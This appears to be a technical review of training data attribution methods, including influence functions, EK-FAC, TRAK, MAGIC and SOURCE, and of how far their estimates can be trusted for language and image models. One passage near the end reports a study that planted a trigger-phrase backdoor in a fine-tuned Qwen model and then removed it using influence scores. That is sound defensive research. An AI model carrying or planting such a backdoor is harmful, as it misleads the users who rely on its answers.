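For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has a billion billion entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take two exabytes, and the formula also requires inverting the matrix. The derivation also assumed that training had reached a single lowest point, but real training stops earlier, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions, where the formula fails. As Zhu and Cangelosi explain, the usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$. This treats the network's outputs as linear in its weights near their current values, so the approximated loss never curves downwards. Adding a small constant $\lambda$ along the diagonal keeps flat directions from producing enormous estimates. The score becomes $q^{\top}(G + \lambda I)^{-1} g_i$.

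Software can apply an inverse without writing it out. For example, one way to compute 0.4/5 without dividing is to start with $v = 0$ and repeatedly replace $v$ with $v - 0.1(5v - 0.4)$. This gives 0.04, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.075, approaching 0.08. Each round needs only a multiplication by the curvature, which for a large network takes about as long as computing one or two gradients. But networks have both steep and flat directions. Where the curvature is 0.05 instead of 5, the same step size removes only half a percent of the remaining error per round, and a much bigger step would make the values in the steep directions diverge. The procedure can therefore take thousands of rounds for each query.

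Kronecker-factored curvature avoids the iteration by using the structure of a network layer. The gradient of a layer's weights for one example is a product of two short lists, the layer's inputs $a$ and the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs, $\delta$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the curvature matrix has a trillion entries. The approximation is

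$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}] \otimes \mathbb{E}[\delta \delta^{\top}]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples and $\otimes$, the Kronecker product, multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. Each factor has only a million entries, and inverting the two factors is enough to invert the product. This treats layers as independent of each other, and inputs as unrelated to output gradients, which is only roughly true. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps the directions that the two factors define but measures the curvature along each one directly. Wang and colleagues credit Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) with using it to bring influence functions to language models with billions of weights.

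EK-FAC is fast, but more computing time doesn't make it more accurate. Wang and colleagues' algorithm, ASTRA, therefore runs the iterative method and uses EK-FAC to rescale the steep and flat directions so that they converge at similar speeds. It usually finished within 200 rounds. It reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when scores from several trained models were averaged. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, the averaged version reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Leaving out the flat directions lowered the LDS. These results suggest that influence functions have performed poorly on neural networks at least partly because of inaccurate computation, rather than the idea itself.

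### Projection

Even with a good inverse, searching the training data takes a lot of computation, because it requires a gradient for every example. *LoRIF* (2026) points out that EK-FAC recomputes these gradients for each new batch of queries. Storing them isn't feasible either, since the gradients for 365 million passages and a model with 8 billion weights would take up about six exabytes at two bytes per number.

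Random projection shrinks each gradient to a short list of numbers while roughly preserving the products between gradients, which the formula needs. For example, the product of the lists (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. The method gives each position a random sign, the same in both lists, and adds up each list. With signs (+, +) the sums are 3 and 4, and their product is 12. With signs (+, −) the sums are −1 and 2, and their product is −2. The other two sign patterns give the same products, so the average over all patterns is 5, the original product. Long lists have too many patterns to try them all, but a few thousand random ones give a usable estimate. Each gradient then needs only one stored number per pattern.

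The method called TRAK applies this to whole gradients. In the notation of *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), its scores are

$$\tau = \phi(z)^{\top} (\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1} \Phi^{\top} Q$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the projected gradient of the query, $\Phi$ stacks the projected gradients of all the training examples, and $Q$ adjusts for how strongly each example's loss responds to the model's output. The matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ takes the place of the Hessian and is small enough to invert. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tests TRAK with 4,000 numbers per gradient and with 126,976. At 4,000, the six exabytes would become about three terabytes. Even the table of random signs is a problem, since *TRAK* (2023) estimates more than a terabyte for a model with 300 million weights and only 1,024 output numbers. The code generates the entries as it needs them and never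 stores the table.

These approximations reduce accuracy. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the errors mathematically for models with fewer weights than examples. Treating the network as linear introduces a substantial error, but the estimates still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Projecting the gradients to too few numbers can destroy even that separation. TrackStar, the gradient-based method that Chang and colleagues compared with keyword search, also relies on projection. They built an index of projected gradients for the 365 million passages and compared each query with all of them, without first narrowing the search by keyword.

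### Differentiating through the training run

Everything so far pretends that the final weights are the bottom of a valley and ignores how training got there. The alternative, called unrolling, follows the effect of a missing example through the training steps themselves. Suppose that each batch holds one example and that training skips example $i$ at step $t$. The weights then differ by $\eta g_i$ after that step, and each later step changes the difference, because the later gradients are now computed at slightly different weights. After $T$ steps it is approximately

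$$(I - \eta H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta H_{t+1}) \, \eta \, g_i$$

where $H_s$ is the Hessian of the batch at step $s$.

The line example shows how this approach relates to the influence function. Suppose training has settled at a slope of 1.6 and continues with a step size of 0.1, using both points at every step. Leaving out (2, 3), which has a gradient of 0.4, shifts the slope by 0.04 in a single step. Since the curvature is 5, each later step halves any earlier shift (1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5). If the point is missing from many steps, the shifts remaining at the end are 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and so on, which add up to 0.08, the same value the influence function gave. The two approaches differ when training stops before it settles, or when an example appears only in an early stage.

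Exact unrolling needs the weights at every training step, which for years confined it to tiny models. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, knew of no exact use on a model with more than 300,000 weights. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. It can be used without knowing at which step an example appeared. In their tests it used six checkpoints and usually three segments, and took about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions. Using a single training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than EK-FAC, TRAK and the other methods they tried. It did especially well when training had stopped early or had gone through two stages with different data, as chatbot training does. In the SOURCE formula, a later stage removes an early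 example's effect along directions of high curvature and mostly preserves it along directions of low curvature.

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, calculates influence exactly. It works backwards through training from the query gradient at the final weights. At each step, it records how much every example in the batch contributed, then updates the gradient for the step before. To save memory, it stores a few intermediate states and recomputes the others. One backward pass covers all the training examples but only one query, and takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a single query on an image classifier, TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC, but their compute barely increases with more queries, while MAGIC's increases in proportion.

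MAGIC's results are far better than those of the other methods in this section. With a random 1% of the data removed, its LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights. For Gemma, TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes, while the other two were off by orders of magnitude. MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because it still extrapolates linearly from the full data set.

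To use MAGIC, the investigator must be able to replay the run exactly, with the same random start, data order and optimizer. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in how much an example counts has a steady, predictable effect. Many standard training recipes aren't smooth and need changes. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the attribution after that, but the data from those steps then receives no score.

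The accuracy of an influence estimate depends on how it models the optimizer. Most language models train with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of past gradients, so removing an example also changes later step sizes. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares an unrolling method that treats AdamW as plain gradient descent with one that accounts for these adjustments. It checks both against retraining with one example missing from one step. The correction raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a Llama model with a billion weights. When the Llama model's learning rate (the step size $\eta$) was 12 times higher, the corrected method's correlation was only 0.28. Each step adds a small error from treating a curve as a straight line, and the total error grows with larger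 steps or longer runs.

MAGIC also becomes unreliable on long runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, applied it to the whole training run of an 86-million-weight language model, 30,518 steps from a random start. The backward gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even 0.4% compounds over the run to a factor of about $10^{53}$, too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and nearly half the scores came out as infinite or undefined. Capping the gradient's growth produced finite scores, but their LDS was only about 0.2. On stretches of 100 steps in a somewhat larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99. MAGIC's near-perfect LDS on fine-tuning and other short runs therefore cannot be assumed to carry over to pretraining.

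### Many queries at once

A method that needs the compute of several training runs per query is practical for one puzzling answer but not for thousands. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute by sending weighted mixtures of queries back through training. Because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, one backward pass on a mixture returns the same mixture of the queries' scores. The method runs a limited number of these passes, each paired with an extra forward pass, and then approximates each query's scores by the closest combination of the measured mixtures.

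The best way to choose the mixtures depends on the goal. One algorithm, MAGE, aims to minimize the total error in the scores. The other, SPELL, aims for a high LDS. With 100 backward passes for 500 queries on an image classifier, MAGE had a relative error of 0.16 and SPELL had 0.78, but SPELL had the higher LDS, 0.45 against 0.34. A few queries with very large scores dominate the total error, whereas the LDS counts every query equally.

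The table lists LDS results for the main methods. The first two rows come from the test with random halves of the data, so they aren't comparable with the others, which come from tests that remove 1% of the data and keep the randomness fixed.

| Method | Model | LDS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | ResNet-9 | 0.25 | Wang and colleagues |
| ASTRA, averaged over several models | ResNet-9 | 0.6 | Wang and colleagues |
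| Earlier methods (TRAK, EK-FAC) | ResNet-9 | 0.25 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | ResNet-9 | 0.96 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| MAGIC, 500 passes for 500 queries | GPT-2-style model, fine-tuning | 0.995 | Chen and colleagues |
| SPELL, 100 passes for 500 queries | GPT-2-style model, fine-tuning | 0.55 | Chen and colleagues |
| SPELL, 50 passes for 500 queries | GPT-2-style model, fine-tuning | 0.39 | Chen and colleagues |

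SPELL uses a fifth of the passes but achieves a bit over half of the score. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source library for data attribution, used 400 retrained copies of GPT-2 and obtained scores for MAGIC, SOURCE and EK-FAC comparable to the published ones.

All these methods score examples separately and add up the results. Gunn (2026) argues in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that addition is least reliable where people may most want an answer, such as when removing many closely related works by one artist. Gunn's alternative also records how examples interact. It gives every example a random number $\psi_i$ and runs training with that example's loss multiplied by $1 - z\psi_i$, keeping $z$ as an algebraic symbol. Each weight then becomes a short polynomial in $z$ instead of a single number. The coefficient of $z$ contains a random mixture of the examples' separate effects,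 the coefficient of $z^2$ a mixture of the effects of pairs, and so on. To predict a deletion, the investigator uses the deleted examples' random numbers to extract their share of the mixture, much as the random signs recovered a product of 5. Averaging over many such runs reduces the noise.

This work happens before anyone chooses a query, and predicting the effect of a deletion afterwards takes no further training. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the numbers of training runs and stored model-sized files both grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so an error of 0.1 requires roughly 100 of each, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Gunn proves that the error can be made as small as desired if training is stable, which roughly means that the higher coefficients shrink fast enough. So far, the evidence that training is stable comes from small experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model.

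## How far can influence estimates be trusted?

Two influence methods can rank the same training examples in different orders and both be accurate. Researchers usually blame such disagreements on approximation error, but Li and colleagues argue that the methods are often measuring different things. An influence score has a definite meaning only after someone has made three choices. The behaviour is the quantity to explain, such as the loss on a sentence. The intervention is the change to the training data, such as removing an example or giving it extra weight. The counterfactual training process is the way the changed data lead to a new model, which could be full retraining or a single further step. After these choices, the influence of example $k$ on query $q$ is

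$$I(q,k) = \mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta_k) - B(q;\theta)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta_k$ for the weights after the intervention on example $k$, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over any randomness in training.

Li and colleagues' exact calculations for a classifier of clothing images show how much each choice matters. They trained the classifier on 20,000 images, ranked 1,000 candidate images by influence for each of 1,000 queries, and then changed one choice at a time. Kendall's τ, which measures the agreement between two rankings, is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. A value of 0.41 means the rankings put about 70% of pairs in the same order.

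| Choice changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and the right class's lead over its closest rival | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | Loss and the right class's raw score | 0.41 |
| Intervention | Removal and a very small extra weight | 0.98 |
| Intervention | Removal and an extra weight 10,000 times larger | 0.77 |
| Training process | One further step and five further steps | 0.96 |
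| Training process | One further step and letting the model settle | 0.04 |

Loss and raw score can disagree because the probability of the right class also depends on the scores of the other classes. A training image of a shirt might raise the score for "shirt" but raise the score for "coat" even more, so that it helps as measured by raw score and hurts as measured by loss.

If large language models behave at all like the classifier in the last row, the single extra training step in Chang and colleagues' test is weak evidence of what would happen if someone removed a passage and retrained the model. Li and colleagues found that even removal and reweighting gave unrelated rankings in a small neural network, with correlations of −0.05 and 0.06.

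### Training randomness

Even when the question is precise, the answer varies from one training run to the next. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this variation for single examples. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs, then retrained them without each image in turn, using ten random starts and keeping the last five checkpoints of each run. For each pair of training and test images, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least as large by chance if removing the training image did nothing. Researchers conventionally look for values below 0.05.

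The average p-value was 0.33 for the digits and 0.69 for the photographs, so for a typical pair the noise hid any effect. Part of that noise came from the random start. When Nguyen and colleagues held the start constant and varied only the data order, the average fell to 0.025 for the digits but was still 0.49 for the photographs. With a larger model, the average for the digits rose to 0.79, even with a constant start. Pairs with a clear effect across runs were rare, and Nguyen and colleagues advised trusting influence estimates only for those.

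A stable estimate doesn't prove that the effect is real. On the digits with varying starts, one method, which compares the directions of two gradients, had an average p-value of 0.003, while the true effects had an average p-value of 0.33. The method gave consistent scores for effects that retraining could not reliably detect.

A little arithmetic shows why single examples are so hard to test. Suppose a behaviour varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and removing an example shifts its average by $\delta$. With $n$ runs on each data set, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For the shift to be twice that size, we need

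$$n = 8\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.01, that means 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. The shift from a single example also tends to shrink as the data set grows.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". They treat a training run as one random draw from the distribution of models that a data set could produce. The influence of an example is the change in that distribution when the example is removed. A method can predict the distribution well even if its predictions correlate poorly with the result of a single retraining.

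Averaging over training runs can hide large effects. Suppose a model always gives a sentence a probability of 0.5 when a certain document is in the training data. Without the document, half the runs give 0.1 and half give 0.9. The average is still 0.5, so the document has no influence on average, even though removing it would change every model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case of this in a small curve-fitting task. Removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another barely moved the average but made the predictions much more variable. For a network trained on handwritten digits, they used influence functions to find images whose removal would make its outputs vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

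The distributional view also gives influence functions a better justification. Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that the loss doesn't need to have a single lowest point, as is usually assumed, if training continues long enough, with suitably shrinking steps, and settles in some local minimum. Following an example's effect through the training steps then gives the same answer as the influence function at that minimum, except along directions where the loss is flat. In a network that predicts concrete strength, the correlation between the two calculations reached about 0.9 late in training. The proof has further technical conditions, and language models usually stop training before they settle, so the proof supports using influence functions on them only as an approximation.

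The evidence on whether the estimates match the true distribution is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues averaged over their runs and found that no method's average scores correlated with the average true effects on the digits. Mlodozeniec and colleagues, however, report that common methods can approximate the leave-one-out distribution well. The findings may differ because Nguyen and colleagues' reference came from only ten starts and was too noisy.

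Neither result settles whether a particular chatbot would have written a sentence without someone's article. The distributional answer is a probability. MAGIC's answer is not, but it applies only to one random start and data order.

### Testing grammar with and without the evidence

Influence rankings for language models are hard to check because nobody knows which examples should be at the top. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment in which they knew at least some of those examples. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one model on all the text and another only on the sentences without that property. When the full model gets a question right and the other gets it wrong, the removed sentences are the likely reason, so a good influence method should rank them highly.

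They trained models of the GPT-2 type, with up to 356 million weights, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. They studied four constructions, using pairs of sentences that differ in one feature:

- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Reflexive pronouns: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Word order in questions: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?".
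- Words that need a negative or similar context: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".

For each pair, they ranked a sample of five million training sentences by how much more influence each had on the correct version than on the incorrect one:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, \text{correct}) - I(z, \text{incorrect})$$

They then counted how many of the top ten sentences contained the construction. They compared three estimators against a baseline, BM25, which is a standard formula for keyword search. GradSim measures gradient similarity and ignores curvature, TrackStar is Chang and colleagues' method, and K-FAC uses the Kronecker-factored curvature described earlier.

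The table gives results for the largest models, including two that Sindlinger and colleagues tested on facts. The last column covers only the questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

| Property | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, filtered model | Best share of top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| Words that need a negative context | 86.0% | 54.0% | 51% |
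| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

Filtering lowered accuracy on three of the four grammatical constructions to around chance (50%) or below. Accuracy on the fourth, quantifiers, barely fell, probably because the filter missed some of the relevant sentences. K-FAC was the best estimator on all four constructions, and GradSim was usually the worst.

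Keyword search scored 100% on reflexive pronouns and about the same as K-FAC on questions, but did worse on the other two constructions. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because "himself" and "herself" are the only words that differ between the two versions, and Sindlinger and colleagues had found the reflexive sentences by matching those same words.

A sentence that lacks the construction may still have helped the model learn it. Many of the misses contained related evidence, such as "The boy hurt his knee", which also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. In related work that Sindlinger and colleagues describe, Dai and colleagues (2026) removed the most influential sentences that their grammatical filters had not matched. This reduced accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so at least some apparent misses were real influences. The labels also contain errors.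 In a hand check of 100 sentences, the filter for questions found only 62% of the true cases, and 62% of the sentences it flagged were correct.

For reflexives and words that need a negative context, ranking sentences by their influence on the correct version alone worked much less well than ranking them by the difference between their influence on the correct and wrong versions. Someone investigating a chatbot's answer often has no matching wrong version to compare it with.

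### Why facts are harder

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used relations such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and kept only those whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. This left 601 facts for the openly licensed text and 3,221 for Wikipedia. To get a fact right, a model had to rank the correct answer above every alternative in three different wordings. For each fact the full model got right, they removed every training sentence containing both names, along with sentences containing only one of the names if that name was not too common.

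Accuracy fell by less than four percentage points. On Wikipedia, the full model knew 261 facts that the filtered model didn't, but the filtered model knew 158 that the full model didn't. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to competition between answers. For instance, removing sentences about Warsaw can make it easier for the model to choose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. But the two models saw their data in different orders, and there was only one run of each, so chance probably explains some of the changes in both directions. If so, some of the 261 facts didn't depend on the removed sentences, and the influence methods weren't wrong to miss them.

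Only 19% of the top-ten sentences that K-FAC chose for the Wikipedia model contained both names, and 66% contained just one. Sentences with one name might still matter, because a model trained on many mentions of "Paris" may favour it as an answer to any question about capitals. Earlier work also found that models can recall some facts even when no training sentence mentions both names. Other results look more like side effects of the method. About 22% of the sentences had no main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think these rank highly because the method scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

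Larger models show similar problems. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues (2025) on models with 7 and 35 billion weights, where documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Chang and colleagues found that keyword search was better than influence estimates at finding such documents, and Akyürek and colleagues (2022) found the same when they fine-tuned a model on facts it hadn't known.

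Keyword search did poorly on facts in Sindlinger and colleagues' main comparison, largely because of the subtraction. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so after subtraction any sentence about France scores well, even if it doesn't mention Paris. Keyword search improved substantially when they ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, so it is a sensible first choice for finding a passage that states a fact.

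### Different methods choose different images

*Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) compares methods more directly, using each one to choose the 2% of training images with the most influence on a picture made by an image generator. On a collection of artworks, two methods usually shared less than 35% of their choices, compared with 2% for random choices. The highest overlap, 60.7%, was between D-TRAK and DAS, two closely related gradient-based methods. DAS shared only 13.9% of its choices with CLIP, which ranks images by visual similarity, so a royalty scheme based on DAS would reward mostly different pictures from one based on CLIP.

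Serrà and colleagues tested whether the chosen images mattered by removing the top 2% for each of 20 generated pictures, up to 40% of the data in total, and retraining the generator from scratch. They then produced the pictures again from the same random noise. When they removed the same number of images at random, the new pictures were strikingly similar to the originals, so a larger change is evidence that a method found images that mattered. They scored each method by the probability that a picture changed more after the method's removals than after random ones, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

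On the artworks, DAS scored 0.76, D-TRAK 0.75 and CLIP 0.65. Serrà and colleagues' own method, MUCS, scored highest at 0.84. It makes a copy of the generator forget the picture, then checks which training images the copy handles worse. DAS and CLIP both beat chance even though their selections overlap so little. This makes sense if many training images each contribute a little, because several different sets could then have a similar effect. A method can therefore score well on this test without having found the only set of images that mattered.

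Combining the methods didn't reliably help. It raised the score from 0.76 to 0.80 on captioned photographs, where MUCS alone was weakest, but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.83 on another set of small photographs.

### Where the estimates are useful

Influence estimates are better supported for averages or groups than for individual examples. In most of Sindlinger and colleagues' grammar tests, sentences with the construction being tested had a higher average score than sentences without it, even when many of the ten highest-scoring sentences lacked it. The exceptions were reflexives with GradSim and K-FAC, and words that need a negative context with GradSim. An investigator could therefore have reasonable evidence that a type of sentence helped the model without being able to identify the individual sentences responsible.

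Groups are also easier to test by retraining. If ten examples each shift a behaviour by 0.01 in the same direction, and their effects add up, removing all ten would shift it by 0.1. This reduces the number of runs needed on each side in the earlier calculation from 800 to 8.

A behaviour measure that fits the question can greatly improve an influence method's results. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on 5,000 school science questions with answers and explanations. They had put wrong answers in 500 examples and mismatched explanations in another 500. They scored how well each method found one kind of error, on a scale where 1 is perfect and about 0.1 is chance. For wrong answers, measures based on the answer scored between 0.64 and 0.94, while the loss on the explanation scored between 0.11 and 0.13. For mismatched explanations, the loss on the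 explanation worked better, scoring 0.60 with GradSim, compared with 0.24 for a measure based on the answer.

The best measure also depends on the method. In a search for mislabelled photographs, Li and colleagues replaced the loss with the raw score of the correct class. This raised the result from 0.35 to 0.60 for TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over several checkpoints, but lowered it from 0.54 to 0.42 for a method based on inverse curvature. They recommend trying several measures and, where possible, removing the selected examples and retraining.

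Li and colleagues did this for a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger. Another version of the science data included 500 examples that taught Qwen to give a wrong answer when a certain phrase appeared in a certain context. The backdoor worked 81% of the time. They then used TracIn, with the raw score of the wrong answer as the behaviour, to select 500 examples for removal. After retraining, the backdoor worked only 5% of the time, about the same as when they removed exactly the 500 harmful examples, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed. Removing the examples selected by GradSim, TRAK or another gradient-based method left the backdoor almost intact. The test was favourable, since one training example in ten carried the backdoor and the researchers knew which behaviour to look for.

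## How much depends on which records of training were kept?

Li and colleagues could check their backdoor result because they had trained the model themselves. They had the data, the code and the settings, so they could take out 500 examples and run the training again. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has much less to work with. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, distinguish three levels of access:

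| What the investigator has | What the investigator can do | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| The training algorithm | Retrain without an example | The training procedure |
| Checkpoints, and details such as learning rates | Follow an example's effect through the run | One training run |
| The final model only | Compute gradients at the final weights, or train further | The finished model |

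Leave-one-out and MAGIC need the training algorithm, and SOURCE needs checkpoints. Gradient similarity and ordinary influence functions need only the final weights. An investigator who has the algorithm but lacks the resources to run it is limited to the same methods as one who has only the final model.

Wei and colleagues argue that someone with only the final model has to measure its sensitivity to an example instead of the example's contribution. Contribution, which leave-one-out measures, is how much the example did to make the model what it is, and measuring it this way requires the training algorithm to retrain the model. Sensitivity is how much the finished model would change if training continued without the example.

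### Training the finished model further

To measure sensitivity, Wei and colleagues take two copies of the finished model and keep training both, one on all the data and one on everything except example $i$. The score is the difference in behaviour:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\left[B(\theta + \Delta_{-i}) - B(\theta + \Delta)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the finished weights, $\Delta$ for the change from further training on all the data, and $\Delta_{-i}$ for the change from further training without example $i$. The subtraction is necessary because developers usually stop training before the weights have converged, so further training changes the model even when no example is removed. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over different orders of the data.

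The line from earlier had settled at a slope of 1.6, so further training on both points changes nothing. Further training without (2, 3), with a step size of 0.1, raises the slope to 1.64 after one step and 1.86 after ten, and it approaches 2.00, the true leave-one-out answer. Further training without (1, 2) lowers the slope to 1.56 after one step, and it approaches 1.50. The two points seem equally important after one step, because removing either moves the slope by 0.04, but in the long run (2, 3) matters four times as much. Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training to use.

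For the line, sensitivity and contribution agree if training continues for long enough. They can differ for a neural network because its loss has many valleys. Suppose a document early in training pushed the model into one valley instead of another. Further training without the document starts in that valley and may never leave it, so a document that made a large contribution could have almost no measurable sensitivity.

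Further training also takes a lot of compute, because it needs a separate run for each example and each data order. Wei and colleagues showed that the common gradient-based methods all approximate it. If the further training is short and we treat the loss as linear, the score is proportional to $q^{\top} g_i$, the dot product of the query gradient and the example's gradient. If we include the curvature, the score becomes the influence function. This derivation doesn't assume that training had reached a minimum of the loss, but if it hadn't, the usual influence formula leaves out a correction term.

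They tested the approximations on small networks trained on four tabular datasets, on the image classifier ResNet-9, and on BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of sentences. For each model, they left out 50 or 100 training examples, one at a time, and averaged the results over 100 orderings of the data. They compared the lists of scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated.

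The plain gradient product matched brief further training best, but the match worsened as training continued. Influence functions held up better over longer training but never matched as well as the gradient product did at its best. TRAK did poorly with a single model, the only version possible at this level of access. All the methods did much worse on images and text than on tables, and Wei and colleagues concede that the methods may not be approximating further training at all on images and text. Li and colleagues' comparison of rankings suggests that even a good match to brief further training would be weak evidence about leave-one-out.

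"Final model only" is a slightly misleading name, because Wei and colleagues assume that the investigator also has the training data. Further training needs that data, and so do the gradient-based methods, since nobody can compute the gradient of an example they don't have. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. Without the data, they say, the task is no longer attribution, and the usual question becomes membership, or whether a given document was in the training data (which authors can prepare for by planting marks in their documents). They also point to laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to publish detailed summaries of their training data, though a summary isn't enough to compute a gradient.

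### Substitute models

Many commercial developers don't release their weights, but an investigator who has the training data can still train a substitute model and calculate influence on that. Zhang and colleagues did this with TRAK and then checked the scores against 50 retrained versions of the real model. The table gives some of their results. The rows marked "same design" show the results an investigator would get by guessing the real model's design exactly.

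| Real model | Substitute | Size compared with the real model | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | Same design | 1 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-9 | Smaller version of ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-9 | TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-9 | Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Same design | 1 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | A GPT-2 with 3.7 million weights | 0.03 | 0.10 |

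The substitute model's design mattered more than its size. Zhang and colleagues conclude that substitutes work if the investigator knows the real model's general architecture, and fail if the investigator has to guess it. Even knowing the general architecture may not be enough, because ResNet-18 scored only 0.10 despite belonging to the same broad family as ResNet-9. DistilGPT2 scored nearly as well as the real design, but all the GPT-2 scores are low.

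If the developer lets people query the model, an investigator can train the substitute to imitate its answers. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the substitutes' outputs moved closer to those of the real models, but the LDS barely changed; two models can give the same answers and still have very different gradients.

Zhang and colleagues also computed scores from GPT-2 before it was fine-tuned on the data. The LDS was 0.18, compared with 0.16 after fine-tuning. Using the model before fine-tuning saves computing power, but the result may also mean that the scores mostly reflect general relations between pieces of text and very little of the particular training run.

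### What a developer could save

A developer could avoid most of these problems by saving a few things during training. The order of the data takes up very little space. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a log with a 32-byte record for each microbatch, a portion of a batch small enough for the hardware to process at once. The record contains the random seed, the learning rate, the step number and some error checks. A separate list gives the identifiers of the examples in order.

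For a Pythia run with 143,000 steps and 32 microbatches per step, these records would take up about 146 megabytes. A list identifying the 146 million sequences would add about 1.2 gigabytes, at eight bytes per identifier. A single checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes.

With the log and a checkpoint from before an example first appeared, the developer can replay the rest of training with that example's loss set to zero and everything else unchanged. This is an exact leave-one-out test for one random start and data order. The checkpoint has to include the optimizer's running averages, because each update depends on them as well as on the weights.

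Abdullah X tried this on further training of existing models. For a Pythia model with 2,775,208,960 weights, replaying the log without any deletions reproduced the finished model exactly. Replaying it without a random 5% of the examples, whose text had been deleted from storage, matched every weight in a separate reference run. In tests on a smaller Pythia model, dropping the examples and packing the rest into new batches produced different weights. So "the model without these examples" could refer to more than one model, even with the same random start.

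Replay saves little time if the examples are scattered through training. On average, the first of nine randomly placed examples comes a tenth of the way through the run, so the developer would have to repeat the other 90%. Abdullah X also used a single GPU for each run, whereas developers train large models on many GPUs.

Saving the random seeds is not enough to make a run repeatable. Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, on a computer that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. GPU software often picks whichever order is fastest at the time, so the order can vary from run to run.

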